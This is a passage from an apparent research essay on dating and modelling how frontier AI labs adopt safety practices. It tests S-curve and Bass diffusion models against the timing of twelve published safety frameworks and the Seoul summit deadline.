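| A quarter | 20 |
| A sixth | 30 |

The same uncertainty affects adoption trends. If a new law made every company publish its test results, the number of apparent adopters could jump from five to thirty in a year even if no company ran more tests.

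How much a researcher can infer from one lab's silence depends on how often labs that use a technique say so. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a lab uses a technique, and then finds that it has published nothing about it. If 90 percent of users would have mentioned the technique, the chance that this lab uses it is now:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 13 percent

If only 10 percent would have mentioned it, the chance is still 57 percent, so she has learned almost nothing. Both calculations assume that no lab claims to use a technique it doesn't use.

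The White House study shows how much the significance of a company's silence can vary between practices. All sixteen companies had reported on what their models could do, which helps to sell them, so silence would have been surprising. Hardly any had described a programme for catching spies among their own staff, and for those that hadn't, "unknown" is a much better entry than "no".

### Putting limits on a date

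If a lab doesn't say when it adopted a technique, a researcher can often find the earliest and latest possible dates. The latest is the date of the first document that reports the technique. The earliest may be the date of the last document before that one, but only if the lab would have mentioned the technique there had it been using it.

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. It attaches a digital signature to every request it sends, which the website can check against a key OpenAI has published. This makes it harder for another program to impersonate the agent and easier to establish afterwards what the agent did. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent with such signatures.

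The Index describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, so OpenAI must have been signing ChatGPT Agent's requests by then. It could not have started signing the public product's requests before launching it in July 2025, which leaves a window of about five and a half months. A researcher who needed a single date could choose the middle of the window, in early October, and be wrong by less than three months.

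Other documents could narrow the window. OpenAI described the signatures in its own documentation, and an archived copy of that page from August, for example, would make the latest possible date four months earlier. To make the earliest possible date later, the researcher would need a document from after the launch that explained how websites could recognise the agent but did not mention signatures. An ordinary product announcement would not be enough, because announcements leave out most technical details.

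The launch date also puts a bound only on when OpenAI started using signatures in this product. Strictly, adoption is the decision to use a technique, and OpenAI may have made that decision months earlier, while designing the agent. Public documents rarely record such decisions, so it is usually more honest to give the date of the first known use and label it as such.

The adoption of this technique is easier to date than that of most safety techniques, because people outside the lab receive the signatures. A website that kept full records of its visitors could show when the first signed request arrived, much as drugstore records could show when a doctor first prescribed the new drug. Nobody outside a lab has a comparable record of how the lab trained a model.

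The periods in which labs could have adopted a technique often overlap, which makes it risky to rank labs by adoption date. If one lab adopted a technique between March and September and another between June and December, the first lab looks like the earlier adopter. But if each lab was equally likely to have adopted at any time in its period, there is a one in eight chance that the second lab adopted first. Anyone studying whether labs copy each other has to allow for this uncertainty.

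### Better records and their limits

Repeated snapshots can narrow these windows. A researcher who checks the same labs for the same practices every January can date each adoption to within a year. If she uses the middle of the year as her estimate, she will be wrong by three months on average. She will still miss any technique that a lab adopted in February and dropped in November.

The questions also have to stay the same, which is difficult in a field that changes so quickly. The 2025 AI Agent Index used substantially different criteria from the 2024 edition and covered fewer systems in more depth. There were good reasons for the changes, but an agent that appears only in the second edition may already have existed when the first was compiled.

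Rogers warned that repeated questions can also influence the people who answer them, because someone who hears about an innovation every year may become interested in it. This would be a particular problem for the AI Safety Index. If a lab writes a whistleblowing policy because of a question in the Index's survey, the survey will record an adoption that it helped to cause.

Archived copies let researchers consult documents that have since changed or disappeared. Staufer and colleagues archived every web page they used, so others can check their entries. But an archive shows when somebody saved a page, which may be weeks after the lab published it, and it can't include what the lab never made public.

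Rogers suggested interviewing several people in an organisation to check their accounts against each other. At an AI lab, it would help to include former employees and people who opposed the technique, and to ask whether the lab started using it before or after a particular model came out, which is easier to remember than the month. But employees may agree only because they read the same company blog post. When accounts differ, the researcher should report the whole range of dates.

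Interviews are most useful for learning why a lab acted, but they are also least reliable on that question. Holden Karnofsky's explanation of Anthropic's policy change, for example, is a retrospective account of the kind Golden tested. A draft from 2025 would have an advantage over his account because its writer could not have known how people would react to the change.

Labs probably have better records than farmers or doctors did, since computers log much of what happens when a lab trains a model, but these records are hard to get access to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, including training processes, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. These auditors could compare what people remember with what the lab recorded at the time.

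The proposal has four levels of assurance, and only the lowest is within current practice. At that level, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more audits, but they are frank about how far current audits fall short.

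Labs can also influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. If labs allow publication only when the findings are flattering, audits will have the same selection problem as system cards. It would help if the lab and the auditor agreed before the audit on what the auditor will publish. A lab that won't let an auditor describe a technique may still let her confirm the month the lab started using it, which would be enough to rank most labs by adoption date.

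## Can an S-curve be fitted to a dozen labs?

Researchers traditionally plot the running total of adoptions and fit an S-curve to it, usually to estimate how many labs will eventually adopt and how strongly the labs influence each other. A dozen adoption dates are too few to determine either, as the history of safety frameworks illustrates. The curve will nearly always fit anyway, because some S-curve passes close to almost any short series of rising numbers.

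### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

N(t) = m / (1 + e^(−q(t − h)))

Here N(t) is the number that have adopted by time t, and m is the ceiling, the number that will ever adopt. The time at which half of them have adopted is h, q sets how steeply the curve rises, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The same equation can take a more convenient form:

N(t) / (m − N(t)) = e^(q(t − h))

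The left side is the ratio of labs that have adopted to labs that will adopt but haven't yet, and it grows by the same factor in every equal period. If 4 of the 20 labs that will eventually adopt have done so, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. If the ratio doubles every quarter, it will be 0.5 after one quarter (about 6.7 labs) and 1 after two (10 labs).

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that also allows for people who adopt without any influence from earlier adopters. In each period, the number of new adopters n(t) is:

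n(t) = [p + (q/m) × N(t−1)] × [m − N(t−1)]

The first bracket is the chance that each remaining non-adopter adopts in this period, and the second is the number of non-adopters at the end of the previous period. The chance has a fixed part, p, which Bass called the coefficient of innovation, and a part that grows with the share who have already adopted, at a rate set by q, the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic.

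For twenty labs, with p at 0.05 and q at 0.4 per quarter, the model predicts one adoption in the first quarter (0.05 × 20). Once ten labs have adopted, each of the others has a 25 percent chance of adopting in the next quarter, so the model predicts 2.5 adoptions. Once eighteen have adopted, it predicts 0.8, because only two labs are left.

*The Bass Model*, a technical note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, lists the basic model's assumptions: the ceiling and q are constant, anyone can come into contact with anyone else, earlier adopters only encourage later ones, each potential adopter either adopts or doesn't, and the seller's advertising has no effect. Several of these assumptions don't hold for AI labs. Labs alter practices or adopt them in part, and a lab that hears about a rival's bad experience with a technique may be less likely to adopt it.

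A smooth curve also needs many adopters, so that chance events cancel out. In the example, when ten labs remain and each has a 25 percent chance of adopting that quarter, there is a 6 percent chance that none will adopt and an 8 percent chance that five or more will. Either result would look like a change in the trend, even if the model were right. If 10,000 farmers each had the same 25 percent chance, the share adopting would nearly always be between 24 and 26 percent.

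### Ceilings that follow the data

Researchers often don't know the ceiling and have to estimate it along with p and q. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) showed in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that these estimates can be badly wrong. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation, wherever the data stopped, and the estimate of q tended to fall as later observations were added.

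Researchers fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations and re-estimated it as they added more years. When the observed total grew by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent on average, q fell by about 10 percent and p rose by about 15 percent. With that much growth, an estimated ceiling of 1,000 and a q of 0.40 would become about 1,050 and 0.36, although nothing about the adopters had changed.

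To check whether the Bass model was wrong for those innovations, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data that followed the model exactly, apart from random noise. The estimates shifted by about as much. In conditions like those of real marketing studies, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. The bias shrank with more data points and as adoption got closer to the true ceiling. They also tried more flexible versions of the model on six innovations, and the shifts got larger.

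The early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether a small group is imitating quickly or a large group is imitating slowly. Only the later part distinguishes them, and by then a forecast is of little use. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* also found that the direction in which the estimates drift can reverse when the curve is skewed differently.

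Lilien and colleagues say that estimating all three numbers requires at least four observations, but they recommend getting the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of what people intend to buy. Forecasts that borrow p and q from earlier products also have a pro-innovation bias, because nearly all the available figures come from products that sold well. Lilien and colleagues warn of this problem under the name "success bias".

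### The drug that salesmen spread

Even with a known ceiling and plenty of data, an S-curve does not show that adopters influenced each other. If the price of a product falls steadily and most people's maximum price is close to the average, few people will buy it at first, many in the middle and few at the end. The cumulative number of buyers will then follow an S-curve even if the buyers never communicate.

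For decades, *Medical Innovation* (1966), by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, was one of the best-known examples of contagion. They followed 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities who were deciding whether to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. To do this they used pharmacy records, which served as a check on the doctors' memories. They concluded that doctors had influenced one another, and later researchers used their data to argue over how the influence worked.

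Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, asked whether doctors had needed any influence from colleagues to adopt tetracycline. The drug was similar to ones they already used, had fewer side effects and cost patients the same. A doctor could try it on one patient and soon see whether it worked. Lederle, which launched it in November 1953, had the budget to send every doctor in the country two mailings a week for a year, and its salesmen visited constantly. When doctors were asked what had first influenced them, 57 percent credited a salesman and 7 percent a colleague. Colleagues mattered more in the final decision than at first, but 38 percent of doctors named salesmen as the greatest influence, compared with 20 percent who named colleagues.

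Van den Bulte and Lilien then reanalysed the original data with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in the next period. They had 17 months of data on 121 doctors, 105 of whom adopted. The model included each doctor's age, position, reading and attitude to science, and how many of the colleagues who mattered to him had already adopted. They tried four measures of this exposure, two of them from an earlier reanalysis by Ronald Burt.

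To measure advertising, they counted the pages that drug companies had bought in three magazines for doctors. They treated it as a stock that builds up and wears off:

stock this month = new advertising + 0.75 × stock last month

Each figure in the table is a doctor's odds of adopting if all the relevant colleagues had adopted, divided by the odds if none had. (The odds are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting.) A figure of 1 means colleagues made no difference.

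| Colleagues counted | Ignoring advertising | Counting advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Those he consulted or talked to | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, by Burt's measure | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Those with a similar set of contacts | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| The same, by Burt's measure | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Colleagues seemed to have a substantial effect by every measure until the model included advertising. After that, none of the four figures differed significantly from 1, while Lederle's advertising had a clear effect. Lederle's advertising had increased during the same months as the number of adopters, so earlier researchers had mistaken the effect of advertising for the effect of colleagues.

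The study casts doubt on the evidence for contagion more than it shows that contagion was absent. One of the estimates was still 1.7 with advertising included, and 121 doctors may have been too few to detect a modest effect. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that advertising may have made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues may then have persuaded some of them. Their model could have missed this because it treats awareness and persuasion as one step. The advertising figures were also the same for every doctor in a given month, so anything else that grew over the same period might have produced a similar result.

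Iyengar et al. (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, did find contagion in the adoption of a later drug, even after accounting for marketing. The strength of the contagion depended partly on how much of the drug earlier adopters prescribed. Researchers can detect contagion, but they need data on other possible causes of adoption.

### Dating twelve safety frameworks

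Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Five of them are fairly easy to date.

| Company | First published | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | OpenAI's own statement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* |
| Magic | July 2024 | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* |
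| Cohere | February 2025 | Date in the name of the framework's file |
| Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | By March 2025, at least six of them in 2025 | Counts by METR and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* |

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reviewed the existing frameworks in September 2024 and found four. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the date of its own framework in a progress update, and the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the name of Cohere's file. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that more than half of them, so at least seven, came out in 2025. Cohere's was one of those, so at most one of the seven companies in the last row can have published before 2025.

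This gives a total of one framework in September 2023, two in December, three in May 2024, four in July and still four in September. By March 2025 there were twelve, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

A researcher also has to choose the curve's ceiling, and there are at least three candidates. It could be the twelve labs that have published a safety policy, but nobody could have known that number in 2024. It could be the sixteen that promised in May 2024 to publish one, but that group excludes Magic, which published in July 2024. Or it could be twenty, which includes the labs that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six of the twenty as having published nothing by December 2025. Of the other fourteen, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

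### Fitting the curve by hand

A researcher fitting a logistic curve in September 2024 could have used the first count of one framework and the latest count of four. With a ceiling of 16, the ratio of adopters to those yet to adopt rose from 1/15 to 4/12, a fivefold increase in a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, in the next six months, reaching 0.745. The forecast for March 2025 would then be 16 × 0.745 / 1.745, or about 6.8 frameworks. The other forecasts use the same method.

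| Ceiling | Yearly growth of the ratio | Forecast for March 2025 | Forecast for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.5 times | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 5 times | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 4.75 times | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| Actual number | | 12 | 12 |

Between September 2023 and September 2024, the three curves are never as much as a tenth of a lab apart, so the researcher could not have used that year's data to choose a ceiling. All three curves then miss the jump in early 2025. Fitting the curve to every count up to September 2024 instead of two makes little difference. With a ceiling of 16, least squares gives 7.4 for March 2025. If the *Grading Rubric* had overlooked a fifth framework, the forecasts for March would rise to between eight and nine, which is still far too low.

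The forecasts for December 2025 are much better. The curve with a ceiling of 20 is off by less than one lab, but its accuracy is accidental. It shows labs publishing steadily all year on the way to 20, when in fact the number jumped to 12 by March and then stopped rising. A researcher who checked the curve only in December could mistake it for a good model.

Suppose she had refitted the curves in March 2025, using the first count and the new total of 12. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so with a ceiling of 12 the calculation uses 11.5 as the latest count.

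| Ceiling | q per year, data to September 2024 | q, data to March 2025 | q, data to December 2025 | Forecast for December 2025, made in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 17.8 |

The estimated strength of imitation, q, rises sharply and then falls back within fifteen months. If q measured how much the labs influenced each other, that influence would have had to surge in the winter of 2025 and then fade. The only good forecast uses a ceiling of 12, and it is good only because that ceiling equals the last data point. Van den Bulte and Lilien found the same pattern in much larger data sets in 1997.

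### A deadline that looks like contagion

The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. At least seven of the twelve frameworks came out in the first three months of 2025.

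This bunching is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If each of the twelve companies had been equally likely to publish in any of the seven quarters from July 2023 to March 2025, the chance of seven or more publishing in the last quarter would be about 1 in 2,000. The summit set the deadline in advance, so this test doesn't single out a quarter after the fact for being busy. Twelve dates are enough to rule out some explanations, but not contagion, which can also produce a burst of adoption.

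The rate at which the remaining companies published can help distinguish contagion from the effect of the deadline. If labs were copying each other, the rate should have risen as more of them published and been highest after March 2025, when a company without a framework could see twelve that had one. If they were meeting a deadline, the rate should have risen around the deadline and then dropped.

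| Period | Companies still to publish, of 20 | Number that published | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to April 2024 | 20 | 2 | 1.3% |
| May to December 2024 | 18 | 2 or 3 | 1.4–2.1% |
| January to March 2025 | 15 or 16 | 7 or 8 | 16–17% |
| April to December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The rate was roughly ten times higher around the deadline than before it, and then fell to zero. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote a fitting example from the sociologist Max Weber. When it starts to rain, many people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time, in response to the rain and not to each other.

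The comparison does not completely rule out contagion. The eight companies that had not published by March may have been less open to influence from the start, so their rate of zero may be weak evidence about the others. Labs may also have influenced each other earlier, when they decided whether to sign. Three of the sixteen had already published frameworks by the end of May 2024, which probably made the promise look easier to keep, and a company may not have wanted to be the only major lab to refuse. The deadline alone was not enough to make every signatory publish, since several missed it without penalty.

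It also can't explain the earliest frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe the twelve as following the Seoul summit, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs at least five months before it. Magic published its framework in July 2024 without having signed the commitments. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The number of companies subject to the deadline therefore changed while the supposed S-curve was rising.

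Since then, governments have added stronger reasons to publish. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are expected to define measurable levels of risk. The Future of Life Institute counted five leading companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines for such rules approached. If the total rises again in the next few years, these rules may account for much of the increase, which would make it a case of forced selection. A researcher who extended the old curve would record the new adopters as late imitators.

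### Innovators and laggards

Rogers's adopter categories also work poorly for a group this small. His percentages give 0.3 innovators and 1.9 laggards among twelve labs, so the researcher has to round these counts or use the standard deviations that define the categories.

To apply the definitions, suppose that the eight companies that had not published frameworks by September 2024 all did so in February 2025. The average publication date is then October 2024, about 13 months after Anthropic's framework, and the standard deviation is about 6 months.

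| Category | Standard share of 12 | Labs that meet the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 0.3 | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Early adopters | 1.6 | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Early majority | 4.1 | 2 (Google DeepMind, Magic) |
| Late majority | 4.1 | 8 |
| Laggards | 1.9 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the labs belong to the "late majority", and there are no laggards, because the eight companies that had not published are left out. In diffusion research, the late majority are sceptical people who adopt under pressure from their peers. The dates don't support that description of Meta or Microsoft, which had promised to publish by February 2025 and did so at about that time. With 259 farmers, researchers might at least find something that the members of a category had in common. When a category has one member, any difference between it and the others could be peculiar to that company.

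### What can replace the curve

A small group is easier to study closely. Process tracing is a method for explaining a single case. The researcher lists the possible causes, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. For a lab that published its framework in February 2025, the list of causes might look like this.

| Possible cause | Evidence it should have left | Evidence against it |
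|---|---|---|
| The Seoul deadline | A work plan made after May 2024 with the framework due in February | A nearly finished draft from before the summit |
| Imitation of a rival | Notes on rivals' frameworks from before the decision to write one | A decision to write one before any rival had published |
| Demand from customers | Requests for a framework in contract negotiations | Sales staff who had never heard of it |
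| The lab's own test results | A worrying result shortly before work began | No tests for severe risks until afterwards |

Some evidence can rule out a cause. OpenAI published its framework in 2023, so the Seoul deadline did not lead OpenAI to write it. Other evidence, such as an email telling staff to finish the document before the Paris summit, can strongly support one cause because it would be hard to explain otherwise. Much of the evidence is weaker. For example, an earlier copy of METR's index lists xAI's framework as a draft, but a company might publish a draft either because it is rushing to meet a deadline or because it wants comments.

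Process tracing can also separate parts of a decision that have different causes. A lab might publish in February because of the deadline and copy Anthropic's capability thresholds because they were the easiest example to follow. A curve drawn from publication dates would miss this contagion, since it affected what the lab wrote but not when it published.

Process tracing depends on knowing the setting well. Van den Bulte and Lilien did something close to it before they ran any statistics, when they worked out what doctors knew about tetracycline and who had told them. Coleman later recalled that he had never seen the four communities in his own study. That study began when Pfizer asked whether to keep advertising in a medical journal, but the researchers paid little attention to advertising in their analysis. A case history also has the weaknesses of its documents and witnesses, and an explanation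 that holds for one lab may not hold for the next.

A researcher could also compare techniques instead of labs. There are only about a dozen frontier labs, but researchers have proposed many safety techniques, and most labs have left many of them unused. Suppose she lists forty techniques published in 2023, half cheap to run and half expensive. Three years later, she finds that twelve of the cheap ones and three of the expensive ones are each in use at one or more labs. The adoption rates are 60 percent and 15 percent, which suggests that cost matters. She could not have calculated these rates from the fifteen adopted techniques alone. She would still need to check whether the cheap techniques also worked better.

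Hazard models are the natural statistical replacement for the curve because they can include deadlines, laws and the features of each lab. They also use data from labs that have not adopted yet. But they need many adoptions. A common rule of thumb, which statisticians dispute, is at least ten for each explanatory variable. The tetracycline study just met this standard, with 105 adoptions and nine variables. Twelve frameworks would allow only one variable, and a test of contagion against the deadline needs at least two. Even if all twenty companies published frameworks, there would be barely enough adoptions for two variables.

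The model also needs labs to differ in their exposure to earlier adopters at any given time. Doctors differed in whom they talked to, so in any month some had many colleagues who had adopted and others had none. Frontier labs all read each other's announcements on the day they come out. If every lab has the same exposure, it varies only over time, as do deadlines, new laws and the capabilities of the models, so more data of the same kind would not separate their effects.

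Pooling several practices would give a researcher more cases. Twelve labs and ten practices make 120 possible adoptions, and different practices may have different deadlines or none. But she should not treat these adoptions as independent, because one new head of safety could lead a lab to adopt five practices at once. She would also have to assume that the causes of adoption act in much the same way on a whistleblowing policy and on a method for training models.

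### Curves as description

Drawing a curve can be reasonable if it is meant only to describe adoption, not explain it. A plot of the running total shows at a glance that few companies had frameworks in 2024 and that twelve did by the following spring. The Bass model also has a good record where its assumptions roughly hold. In the 1969 paper, it predicted the timing and size of sales peaks well for consumer durables, which have millions of potential buyers.

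A descriptive plot for a dozen labs should rise in steps, since labs adopt one at a time. If only the earliest and latest possible dates of an adoption are known, its step should be drawn as a band. The plot should also show the size of the whole group and mark events such as the Seoul summit. A smooth curve adds no information, and readers may take it as a forecast.

A fitted curve can still serve as a baseline, showing what would have happened if an earlier trend had continued. The curves from September 2024 predicted about seven frameworks by March 2025, and there were twelve. The difference does not measure contagion, but it would give a researcher who had never heard of the Seoul commitments a reason to find out what happened that winter.
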